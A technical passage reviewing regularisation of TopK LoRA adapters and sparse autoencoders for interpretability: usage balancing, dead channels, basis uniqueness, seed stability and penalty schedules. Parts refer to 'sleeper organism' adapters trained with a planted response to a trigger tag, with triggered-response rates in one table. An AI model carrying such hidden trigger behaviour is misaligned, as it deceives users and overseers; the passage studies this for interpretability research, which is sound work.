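To test whether the larger batch helped simply by giving a less noisy estimate of usage, Qiu and colleagues computed the selection frequencies from a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than one processor's share. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the variety of the texts rather than the number of tokens. Reducing the weight of the small-batch loss to a half or an eighth of its original value did not achieve the same result, as perplexity stayed above 8.15.

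Balancing over a larger batch changed specialisation more visibly than performance. With small-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code, maths or English literature, whereas with the larger batch many experts exceeded 0.2 on maths. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequently selected experts, and these hardly overlapped with the experts for code. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured specialisation mainly by selection frequency and studied only pretraining. An expert that is often selected for maths may not have a function that a person could describe.

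Adapters are usually fine-tuned on small batches, so the same problem probably occurs there. Masiak and colleagues, for example, trained on four examples at a time and updated the weights after every eight. A usage penalty computed on four instructions would push each one to use most of the adapter. Keeping a running average of usage over many updates would avoid this.

### Balancing with biases

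The balancing loss conflicts with the main task in training the router. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) calls this a dilemma between specialisation and balance. Confident routing requires sharply peaked scores, but the loss penalises high scores for busy experts. Tokens near a boundary between experts can keep switching between them during training.

Bias-based balancing avoids the extra loss. It adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing the experts, but leaves it out when computing the output. After each batch, the rule described in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 uses this method, Qwen3 uses the loss with a large batch, and both approaches allow experts to specialise by domain.

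Hou and Yurtsever explain how a balancing loss and a bias differ once training settles. The loss stops reducing imbalance when its gradient cancels the task gradient towards uneven usage. The remaining imbalance shrinks as the weight of the loss grows but never reaches zero. A bias keeps accumulating while an expert is below its share, so it can remove the imbalance entirely. They therefore propose a bias that moves in proportion to the error, and in their tests it kept loads more even than the older methods did, at similar perplexity. Complete balance isn't obviously better for interpretability, because the imbalance that a loss leaves behind reflects what helps on the task.

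Biases also don't always achieve balance. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), adding them drastically increased the gap between the most-used expert and the average as the number of experts grew. They would also work less well in an adapter with a ReLU, because a bias could make TopK select a channel whose activation is zero. That channel would add nothing to the output and receive no gradient.

### Keeping gradients alive

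Another way to prevent dead channels is to let the task loss train channels that TopK didn't select. Masiak and colleagues do this with a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the hard selection but computes gradients as if the selection had been soft. If $m$ is the hard mask for a token and $\tilde m = k\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$ is a soft version, the adapter multiplies the activations by

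$$g = m + \tilde m - \mathrm{stopgrad}(\tilde m)$$

The last two terms cancel in the output, but training treats the final term as a constant, so gradients flow through $\tilde m$ to unselected channels whose activations are positive. Unlike a usage penalty, this does not favour even usage. A rarely selected channel can become useful, but it is still selected rarely if the task has little need for it.

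They compared this soft gate with a hard mask and a boundary surrogate. The hard mask passes gradients only through selected channels. The boundary surrogate replaces $\tilde m$ with a sigmoid centred halfway between the smallest selected activation and the largest unselected one, which concentrates the gradient on channels near the cut-off. They used each method to train two adapters on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with 448 channels across seven matrices. The task combined instruction-following with a planted response to a trigger tag.

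| Gradient method | Channels never selected | Planted response when triggered | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft gate | 7 and 4 | 96.6% and 99.2% | 1.1490 and 1.1493 |
| Hard mask | 5 and 2 | 95.0% and 99.7% | 1.1510 and 1.1483 |
| Boundary surrogate | 1 and 1 | 94.2% and 99.2% | 1.1484 and 1.1495 |

At most 1.6% of the channels were dead under any method. The hard mask, which does nothing to rescue unselected channels, left slightly fewer dead than the soft gate. The boundary surrogate left the fewest, but the ranking is uncertain with only two runs per method and so few dead channels. Every write direction had a nonzero length after training. In all three methods, a write direction changes only when TopK selects its channel, so if $B$ started at zero, as is usual, even the dead channels had been active at some point.

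Dead entries were a far bigger problem in the large SAEs of Gao and colleagues, probably in large part because of their scale. An adapter that selects 8 of 64 channels uses each on 12.5% of tokens on average, while an entry in a dictionary of millions is active on a tiny fraction. Gao and colleagues kept entries active by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead entries to reconstruct the remaining error. The second method has no direct equivalent for an adapter, which reconstructs nothing.

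These counts weaken the case for a usage penalty in small adapters. But a channel counts as alive if TopK selects it even once, so usage could still be very uneven. Also, if these adapters were trained with the small usage penalty listed on the model card for the sleeper organisms, that penalty may have helped keep the counts low.

### Concepts differ in frequency

The main objection to a usage penalty is that concepts aren't equally common. *CRAFT* (2026) attributes busy and idle experts to word frequency, since a few words are extremely common and most are rare. *Latent Prototype Routing* (2025) observes that clusters of similar tokens also differ greatly in size, so strictly even usage makes experts less coherent.

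In the four-channel example, suppose 70% of tokens are English, 20% are French and 10% are German, and $k = 1$. Giving each language its own channel produces usage of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, which is the case with a squared distance of 0.29. This is the clearest possible arrangement, and it leaves one channel spare. For every channel to reach 25%, English has to occupy at least three. Two channels could hold only English, the third could hold 20% English and 5% German, and the fourth 20% French and 5% German. The penalty is then zero, but English is split across three channels and German no longer has its own.

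*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) argues that balance and specialisation can coexist because balancing limits how much each expert is used, not what it learns. It proves that perfect balance is compatible with experts specialised in orthogonal directions. But the proof constructs groups of tokens of equal size, and doesn't show that real concepts form such groups.

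Candocia and colleagues tested the objection on artificial data where they knew the right answer. The inputs came from six clusters, each with its own linear rule for the output, and the model had 16 experts. The penalty was the negative entropy of average usage plus a constant. A run succeeded if the fitted distribution came close enough to the true one within 10,000 updates.

| | Equally common clusters | Unequally common clusters |
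|---|---|---|
| True effective number | 6 | 3.79 |
| Effective number in use, no penalty | 6.09 | 3.82 |
| Effective number in use, penalty weight 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 |
| Success rate, no penalty | 100% | 85% |
| Success rate, penalty weight 0.1 | 100% | 85% |
| Success rate, penalty weight 0.4 or more | 25–45% | 25–45% |

Without the penalty, expert usage showed almost exactly how many clusters there were and how much their sizes differed. A light penalty obscured this without reducing the success rate, and a heavy one made most runs fail. The penalty did harm even when the clusters were equally common, because there were more experts than clusters, so using the experts equally required splitting clusters. The model needed about six experts for full accuracy after training without the penalty, but nearly all 16 after training with a strong one.

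These runs used well-separated clusters with linear rules, a setting very different from a language model, and the failed runs might have succeeded with more training. But the splitting follows from the arithmetic and would occur in any model with more channels than equally common concepts.

Rare concepts may matter most to someone checking a fine-tuned model. In the training data of Masiak and colleagues, 4.8% of the examples contained the trigger. A channel that fired on exactly those examples would be easy to interpret, but it would be active on roughly 5% of tokens, compared with 12.5% under even usage. That shortfall alone adds only about 0.0001 to the squared distance, so a light penalty would probably have little effect on the channel. A strong penalty would push it to fire on ordinary text as well, making it harder to recognise. A penalty that applied only below a small minimum usage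 would still discourage dead channels without affecting rare but active ones.

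## Do the penalties determine a unique set of channels?

Any invertible change of basis leaves a linear adapter's output unchanged, so different sets of channels can have the same task loss. A penalty could determine the channels if only one set minimised it. Neither a decorrelation penalty nor an orthogonality penalty on the write directions is enough alone. Together they usually determine a unique set, but those channels needn't match any concepts.

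### One penalty at a time

Suppose the centred activations $z$ of a linear adapter have the identity matrix as their covariance. Take any rotation matrix $Q$, and replace $A$ with $QA$ and $B$ with $BQ^T$. The output stays the same because $Q^TQ = I$. The new activations are $Qz$, and their covariance is

$$E[Qz(Qz)^T] = Q\,I\,Q^T = I$$

The decorrelation penalty is therefore zero for every rotation. Whitening is the statistical term for transforming variables so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that data with covariance $\Sigma$ have infinitely many whitening matrices, $Q\Sigma^{-1/2}$ for every rotation $Q$. Choosing one requires a criterion beyond decorrelation, and each of the five common choices they compare is optimal by a different criterion, such as staying close to the original variables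 or packing the most variation into the first few new ones.

The same happens with orthonormal write directions. If $B^TB = I$, then $(BQ^T)^T(BQ^T) = QB^TBQ^T = I$.

With 8 channels, the change-of-basis matrix $M$ has 64 entries. Requiring unit variances and zero correlations imposes 8 + 28 = 36 conditions, which leaves 28 numbers free. Requiring orthonormal write directions instead also leaves 28 free. Penalties that ignore scale, such as those on correlations or cosines, leave the 8 scales free as well.

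Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, has a similar effect. *PCAE* (2026) describes this for linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data using only linear steps. With no penalty, the model can mix its channels by any invertible matrix and still reconstruct the data equally well. An equal penalty on all the weights leaves only rotations, and an unequal penalty can remove those too.

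### Both penalties together

Now suppose that the activations are uncorrelated, with variances $\lambda_i$, and that the write directions are orthogonal. Write $\hat b_i$ for $b_i$ divided by its length. Leaving out the constant $\alpha/r$, the covariance of the adapter's output is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Bz) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, b_i b_i^T = \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert b_i\rVert^2\, \hat b_i \hat b_i^T$$

Multiplying this matrix by $\hat b_j$ removes every term except channel $j$'s and gives $\lambda_j\lVert b_j\rVert^2\,\hat b_j$. Each write direction is therefore an eigenvector of the output's covariance, or a principal component of the output. Its eigenvalue is the variance that the channel contributes.

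If these variances all differ, the eigenvectors are unique except for their signs. The channels can still appear in any order, and a channel's scale can move between its read and write directions. If two channels contribute equal variance, they can rotate within the plane they span. If the variances are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the channels by a large angle.

Every linear adapter can be rewritten in this form, so both penalties can reach zero without affecting the task loss. Training may still be slow to get there. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) describes the corresponding preference in regularised linear autoencoders as weak.

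### A unique answer can mix concepts

In the original French-and-questions adapter, $A$ was the identity and $B$ doubled the first coordinate. Suppose that both input coordinates have variance 1, and that French texts are often questions, so the coordinates have a correlation of 0.6. The output's covariance is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 4.42 and 0.58, which differ, so it has unique principal components, (0.94, 0.33) and (−0.33, 0.94). Channel 1 now writes about a third as much "question" as "French". Channel 2 has the read direction (−0.66, 0.94), so it responds to questions but French text suppresses it.

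The amount of mixing depends on how much variance each concept contributes:

| French variance in output | Question variance in output | Correlation | Write direction of channel 1 | Decorrelation penalty with one concept per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | (0.94, 0.33) | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | any direction | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.72 |

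When the concepts contribute equally, a correlation of just 0.01 between them makes an equal mixture of the concepts the only solution with zero penalty, although the pull towards that solution is tiny when the correlation is so small.

Overlapping write directions have the same effect. Suppose French and questions are uncorrelated with variance 1, but their write directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first principal component is then (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two directions. The two penalties recover the concepts only if the concepts are uncorrelated and their write directions are orthogonal.

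The answer also depends on what we penalise, so the same update has two different "unique" sets of channels. Requiring orthogonal read directions and orthogonal write directions, with no condition on the activations, gives the singular vectors of $BA$. In the example these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so French and questions stay separate whatever their correlation. This works because the example's read directions were already orthogonal.

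The same problem arises in principal component analysis. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* notes that principal components tend to be hard to interpret because they have many nonzero weights, and recommends rotating them again to get simpler ones. If the components' variances differ, the rotated components cannot have both uncorrelated activations and orthogonal directions.

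Adapters with a single channel also show that a unique channel need not be interpretable. Their read and write directions are fixed apart from scale and sign, but Masiak and colleagues cite earlier work in which the channel's activations were only about as monosemantic as those of ordinary neurons. The one channel has to carry everything the adapter has learned.

### What ReLU and TopK change

With a ReLU, the adapter's channels can no longer be rotated freely without changing its output. On the input (1, 3), the original two-channel adapter outputs (2, 3). The version that uses sums and differences has activations of 4 and −2. Without a ReLU it also outputs (2, 3), but a ReLU sets the −2 to zero and changes the output to (4, 2).

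Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that a ReLU network still allows each channel to be rescaled separately, because multiplying its read direction by a positive number and dividing its write direction by the same number leaves the output unchanged. TopK selection also removes this freedom, because it compares channels with each other. If two channels have activations of 3 and 1 and $k = 1$, TopK selects the first. Multiplying the second channel's read direction by 4 raises its activation to 4, so TopK selects the second instead. Multiplying both read directions by 4 gives activations of 12 and 4, so TopK still selects the first. Masiak and colleagues conclude that only reordering and one common positive rescaling remain.

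This applies to the adapter's behaviour on all possible inputs, but a dataset may not be varied enough to show the difference. Suppose $k = 2$ and French and questions always occur together in the data, with French always stronger. Their sum and difference are then always positive, so the mixed channels produce the same output as the original ones on every example. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) rules out such cases by assuming that no two features always occur together.

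A given TopK function has essentially one set of channels, but two training runs can learn different functions that perform the task equally well.

### When is a sparse code unique?

When there are more directions than dimensions, two different sparse combinations might add up to the same vector. A theorem that Miller and colleagues restate from earlier work gives a condition that prevents this. Let $D$ be a dictionary of directions of length 1, and let $\mu_{max}$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. If

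$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu_{max}}\right)$$

then no vector can be written in two different ways with at most $K$ directions each.

To prove this, suppose that $Dz = Dz'$ for two different codes. Their difference $s = z - z'$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, and $Ds = 0$, so the directions with nonzero entries in $s$ are linearly dependent. The matrix of cosines between those directions therefore has a zero eigenvalue. But its diagonal entries are 1, and each row has at most $2K - 1$ other entries, none larger than $\mu_{max}$ in size. By Gershgorin's theorem, its smallest eigenvalue is at least $1 - (2K-1)\mu_{max}$, which is positive under the condition above and so contradicts the zero eigenvalue.

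Miller and colleagues use $K = 20$, for which the condition becomes $\mu_{max} < 1/39 \approx 0.026$. All two billion pairs among their 65,536 directions would have to satisfy this. The Welch bound narrowly allows it, since it requires a largest cosine of at least 0.0205, but random directions would have a largest cosine of about 0.13, which guarantees uniqueness only up to $K = 4$. Miller and colleagues also penalise the sum of squared cosines, which can be small even when the two directions in a few pairs are nearly identical.

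The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, however. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a weaker one, that no set of $2K$ or fewer directions is linearly dependent. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions satisfy it for $K$ up to 1,152. But this result applies only to codes that reproduce the activations exactly. SAEs only approximate them, so two quite different codes may fit about equally well.

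Both conditions also take the dictionary as given, so they don't imply that training will find the same dictionary twice. Nelson and colleagues prove that two equally accurate encoders can select different features even when the dictionary is perfectly stable.

Nelson and colleagues then show that dictionaries and codes nearly agree between runs if reconstruction error is low, features occur in varied enough combinations, and directions that are active together are close to orthogonal. They turned the last condition into a penalty. For a set $S$ of directions that are likely to interact, it is

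$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in S\\ i\neq j}} c_{ij}^2$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between directions $i$ and $j$. This is the usual orthogonality penalty restricted to directions that tend to be active on the same input. They applied it to SAEs trained on a language model, Pythia-160M, and an image model, DINOv2. Both versions in the table allow negative activations.

| | Pythia-160M, no penalty | Pythia-160M, penalty | DINOv2, no penalty | DINOv2, penalty |
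|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the penalty term | 0.183 | 0.114 | 0.159 | 0.130 |
| Similarity of directions between runs | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| Overlap in features selected by different runs | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.585 |

The penalty made directions that were active together more orthogonal, but it slightly reduced agreement between dictionaries. Agreement about which features to select rose for the image model and fell for the language model. A separate, slower algorithm that searched for the best sparse code became more consistent for both models, so the SAE's simple encoder may be part of the problem.

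Non-unique codes are not a problem for a small adapter, because it computes its activations directly from the input. Its 64 write directions in 2,304 dimensions are also almost always linearly independent, so its output determines its activations whatever the cosines between those directions. It is still uncertain whether another training run would produce the same directions.

### The impossibility theorem

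Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method, even one with a better penalty than decorrelation, can find the true concepts for all data without further assumptions.

Suppose that $d > 1$ independent factors $z$ generate the data, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. By the theorem, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ almost everywhere. In the simplest case, rotating two independent standard normal factors by 45 degrees gives another such pair, in which each factor depends equally on both originals. For other distributions, we can transform each factor to a standard normal one, rotate, and transform back.

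For any process that generates data from $z$, there is therefore another that generates the same data from $f(z)$. A method that uses only the data must return the same representation in both cases, so that representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of $z$ and $f(z)$. Strengthening the penalty doesn't help, because both sets of factors are fully independent.

For adapters, this means no penalty on unlabelled activations is guaranteed to find the true concepts in every dataset. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that a penalty could still succeed on a particular dataset, and that real data may have structure that favours one solution over equivalent ones.

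The theorem also doesn't cover methods that restrict how the factors combine. Locatello and colleagues mention independent component analysis, which can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if the factors aren't normally distributed. A linear adapter's channels are linear functions of its input, so this analysis could apply to them. But the analysis requires full independence, which a decorrelation penalty doesn't enforce and many concepts don't have.

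The theorem is relevant to fine-tuning even though fine-tuning uses labels or example answers. In a linear adapter, these provide no information about the basis. In a TopK adapter, they can influence the channels but don't specify which concept each channel should represent.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods that penalise dependence between latent variables. The random seed and the penalty strength affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Most of the penalties acted on a noisy sample of the latent variables, but users usually take the mean. Stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated but the means more correlated. Similarly, a penalty on a TopK adapter's activations before selection could make them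 less correlated but the selected activations more correlated, and only the selected activations affect the output.

### Assumptions that could settle the choice

Sparsity is the most common assumption. If each text involves only a few concepts, mixed channels will be active more often than pure ones, and the basis with the fewest active channels is likely to be the right one. According to *BLISS* (2026), sufficiently sparse and varied activations determine the directions up to order and scale if the directions are linearly independent, as they usually are in an adapter. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for SAEs that doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance but limits how many can occur in each data point.

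These results assume that the data are sparse combinations of concepts. TopK selection makes the activations sparse whether or not that is true. If French text and questions nearly always occur together, for example, a single "French question" channel is sparser than two separate ones, so training may merge the two concepts.

Miller and colleagues note that data from interventions can make hidden factors identifiable when ordinary observations can't. For example, we could translate each English text into French and leave everything else about it unchanged. Only the French channel would change in the original two-channel adapter, while both channels would change in the mixed version. A penalty on the number of channels that change would therefore favour the original. Such pairs are easy to make for known concepts, but they don't help us find unexpected ones.

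Weak labels can also restrict the choice. Masiak and colleagues labelled the examples that contained a planted behaviour and let them update only certain channels of each adapter. This determined which group of channels held the behaviour, but not how those channels divided it.

### Different seeds, different features

Several groups have tested whether SAEs learn unique features in practice by retraining them with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of pairs of SAEs one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability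 in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each sparsity level. Within each comparison, the SAEs saw the same data in the same order.

| Source | Model | Features per SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Shared by two runs | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Shared by two runs | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, k = 64 | 16,384 | Found in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
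| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, k = 64 | 16,384 | Found in at most 5% of other runs | 10% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 64 | 8,192 | Found in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 256 | 8,192 | Found in both other runs | 3% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the matching rules differ, but a large minority of features, and sometimes a majority, depended on the seed. In the last row, 69% of the features were dead, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

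Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the size of activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of features failed to reappear in ReLU SAEs with about 62 active features, though these SAEs explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices, and argue that researchers should prioritise consistency. Their score averages the similarity of matched features, so it can be high even when many features have no close match. Agreement on individual inputs can also be lower. The standard TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.81 on Pythia-160M, but the overlap between the features that two runs selected was only 0.40.

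Training on more data makes the learned features more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close but only 2% of features matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

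Much of the remaining variation seems to be the rotation problem on a smaller scale. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs spanned similar subspaces, though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had generic directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, removing unstable features damaged reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

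Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had the closer neighbours about 82% of the time. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, so this wasn't simply because crowded regions offer more chances of a match. This is evidence against the idea that an orthogonality penalty would make features more stable by separating them. However, it is a correlation in SAEs trained without such a penalty, so it doesn't establish that pushing features apart would make them less stable.

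It is unclear how closely adapters would follow these patterns. Their channels may agree more between runs because there are far fewer of them, and Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller SAEs. But they may agree less because adapters can perform a task equally well with different updates, whereas the SAEs being compared all have to reconstruct the same activations. Training several adapters and keeping only the channels that recur would be a useful check, because a convincing description doesn't show that a channel will recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred between runs, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly.

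## How are the strength and timing of the penalties chosen?

A penalty's weight λ sets its strength, and a schedule changes that weight during training. Published weights are hard to reuse because the same value can be overwhelming under one formula and negligible under another.

### Why the weights can't be compared directly

An adapter with 64 channels has a correlation matrix with 64 × 63 = 4,032 off-diagonal entries. A decorrelation penalty can sum or average the squares of these entries, and this choice changes the penalty's size by a factor of about 4,000. The table shows how much this choice matters for the weights on the TopKLoRA model card from interpretable-finetuning, which are 0.05 for decorrelation, 0.002 for orthogonality and 0.0005 for usage. It uses a separate hypothetical case for each penalty, with 8 of the 64 channels active on each token.

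| Penalty and case | Formula | Size of penalty | Size times weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation, every correlation 0.1 | Sum of squares | 40.3 | 2.0 |
| | Mean of squares | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Orthogonality, every cosine 0.1 | Sum of squares | 40.3 | 0.08 |
| | Mean of squares | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Usage, the same 8 channels always selected | Squared distance | 0.11 | 0.00005 |
| | Negative entropy, above its minimum | 2.08 | 0.001 |

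The single-layer adapters that Masiak and colleagues trained had a task loss of about 1.15 on ordinary text. The decorrelation penalty would be larger than that if summed, and less than a thousandth of it if averaged. The card doesn't include the formulas, so we can't tell from the weight of 0.05 alone whether the penalty was summed or averaged.

A sum over channel pairs also grows with the number of channels. If the typical correlation stays the same, doubling the channels from 64 to 128 roughly quadruples the sum, because there are about four times as many pairs, but leaves the mean unchanged.

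The effect of the penalty weights also depends on the number of adapted matrices. The card lists the same weights for adapters on 7, 63 and 182 matrices. If the loss sums the penalties over matrices, each matrix's penalty has the same weight in all three adapters, but the total is up to 26 times as large in the biggest adapter as in the smallest. If the loss averages them, the total stays comparable, but each matrix's penalty has 1/26 of the weight in the biggest adapter that it has in the smallest.

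Two LoRA variants show how far apart published weights can be. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, write the update as $P\Lambda Q$. The columns of $P$ are write directions, the rows of $Q$ are read directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds one strength per channel. Their orthogonality penalty is

$$\lVert P^TP - I\rVert_F^2 + \lVert QQ^T - I\rVert_F^2$$

They sum this over all the adapted matrices and use weights from 0.1 to 0.5. In *DisLoRA*, She, Wei and Wang (2025) average an expression of the same form, so that a model with more layers doesn't get a larger penalty just for having them. For a comparison with a fixed weight, they chose 0.00005, which they attribute to an earlier method, *SORSA* (2024). The weights differ by a factor of at least 2,000, but the models, starting points and learning rates also differ.

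### Comparing gradients

Training responds to the gradient of a loss, and a large loss can have a small gradient. The OrthoReg penalty, for example, can't fall below 752 when the update has 768 columns and rank 16. That constant inflates the loss but has no effect on training. A better measure of a penalty's strength is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda\,\lVert\nabla R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L_{task}\rVert}$$

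where both gradients are with respect to the same parameters. It helps to compute it separately for $A$ and $B$. A decorrelation penalty on one adapter's activations has no gradient with respect to that adapter's $B$, and a penalty on write directions has none with respect to $A$. A single ratio for the whole adapter would hide this.

When the penalty is the summed squared cosines between 64 random read directions of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions, its gradient has a norm of about 5.3. This follows from the gradient formula, which gives an average squared norm of $16 \times 63/2304 \approx 0.44$ per direction, or about 28 over all 64. For seven matrices, each with 64 such directions, the combined norm is about 14, and multiplying by a weight of 0.002 gives 0.028.

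In two single-layer runs with the soft gate, Masiak and colleagues recorded median gradient norms of 0.66 and 0.69 during the first third of training. The penalty's gradient would be about 4% of the 0.66 norm. If the loss averaged over all 28,224 entries in the seven matrices, the ratio would be less than two parts in a million. The comparison is rough because their norm covers both $A$ and $B$, and the penalty's gradient comes from the starting weights.

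The ratio also changes during training. In the same two runs, the median norm rose to about 1.0 in the middle third and 1.4 to 1.5 in the last, so a penalty with a constant gradient would have lost about half its relative strength.

The cosine between the two gradients shows whether they conflict, which the ratio doesn't. If the cosine is negative, a small gradient step on the penalty increases the task loss. If it is zero, the step barely changes the task loss, as happens in a plain LoRA adapter when the penalty only changes the basis.

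At the first step, the ratio for $A$ is infinite. LoRA starts with $B = 0$, so the task gradient for a read direction, $(b_i \cdot \delta)\,x$, is zero. Any penalty on the read directions or activations then supplies the only gradient for $A$, however small its weight. Optimisers from the Adam family, which Masiak and colleagues used, make this worse. They divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a tiny gradient can produce an almost full-sized step if there is no other gradient. A small weight therefore doesn't ensure a small effect early in training, although a gradual rise in the learning rate limits the effect.

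### Choosing from a sweep

Gradient ratios give a reasonable range to search, but they don't show which strength is best. To find out, one can train adapters at several strengths, say ratios of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with a few random seeds for each. Plotting the task loss on new data against the desired property then shows the trade-off at each strength. A sensible choice is the strength that most improves the property without raising the task loss by more than the spread between seeds.

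The property plotted against a penalty's weight should be something other than the penalty itself, because the penalty nearly always improves as its weight grows. Miller and colleagues found that stronger orthogonality penalties steadily reduced the overlap between SAE directions without making the features easier to describe. The strictest setting would have looked best on a plot of overlap, but a plot of description accuracy would have given no reason to use the penalty.

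In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza report a similar split in image models. They trained vision transformers at several weights of a loss that encourages spatial locality. The circuits became more concentrated, but the neurons did not become more monosemantic. The best weight can thus depend on whether someone wants to understand single channels or isolate a whole behaviour.

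A sweep also needs to include penalties strong enough to reduce the model's performance. In Miller and colleagues' name-swapping experiment, the inserted name appeared most often at the strictest of the four settings, and maths accuracy hadn't measurably fallen. An even stronger penalty might have worked better or started to do damage.

Sweeping three penalties together at five values each gives 125 combinations, or 625 training runs with five seeds. Sweeping them one at a time takes far fewer runs, but the chosen combination still needs its own test, because the decorrelation and orthogonality penalties together usually select a basis that neither selects alone.

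In a plain LoRA adapter, a change of basis can remove all correlations without changing the adapter's output, so the plot may show no trade-off. The penalty weight then mainly determines how quickly training removes the correlations, and a weak penalty applied for a long time can have the same effect as a strong one applied briefly. With TopK selection, the choice of weight does involve a trade-off.

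### The TopKLoRA schedule

The model card for the sleeper organisms lists a "cubic schedule over first 25%". The number of active channels stayed at 8 throughout, so the schedule evidently applies to the penalties. Masiak and colleagues report 3,939 training steps, so the first 25% is about 985 steps. At eight examples per step, that covers roughly three quarters of the first pass through the 10,500 training examples.

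The card doesn't define the cubic. If the penalties rise from zero to full strength over $T = 985$ steps, there are two natural candidates:

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^3$$

Halfway through the rise, the first gives 0.125 and the second 0.875, so the decorrelation weight would be 0.00625 under the first and 0.04375 under the second.

The difference is larger still at the start. When the learning rate peaks, after 5% of training (about step 197), the penalties would be at 0.8% of full strength under the first formula and 49% under the second. With the first formula, the task shapes the channels almost alone until the penalties increase quickly towards the end of the rise. The penalties in the second formula influence the channels while they are forming and change little in the second half of the rise.

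The card also does not specify whether the weights rise or fall. The table covers both possibilities and gives the total penalty as the equivalent number of steps at full strength.

| Schedule over the first 985 steps | Strength halfway | Equivalent full-strength steps in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Slow start, rising: $(t/T)^3$ | 0.125 | 3,200 |
| Fast start, rising: $1-(1-t/T)^3$ | 0.875 | 3,693 |
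| Slow start, falling: $1-(t/T)^3$ | 0.875 | 739 |
| Fast start, falling: $(1-t/T)^3$ | 0.125 | 246 |

The two rising schedules differ by only 15% in total penalty, because both stay at full strength for the last three quarters of training. The falling schedules apply between a fifteenth and a quarter as much total penalty. For reproducing these adapters, whether the penalty rises or falls therefore matters more than the shape of the schedule. Rising schedules are more common, but the card's wording fits either direction. The direction can be checked in the full training configuration in each adapter's folder.

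The card also labels the three penalties "z_only" without explaining what that means. The letter $z$ usually stands for activations. If all three penalties use only activations, the card's orthogonality term doesn't act on weight directions.

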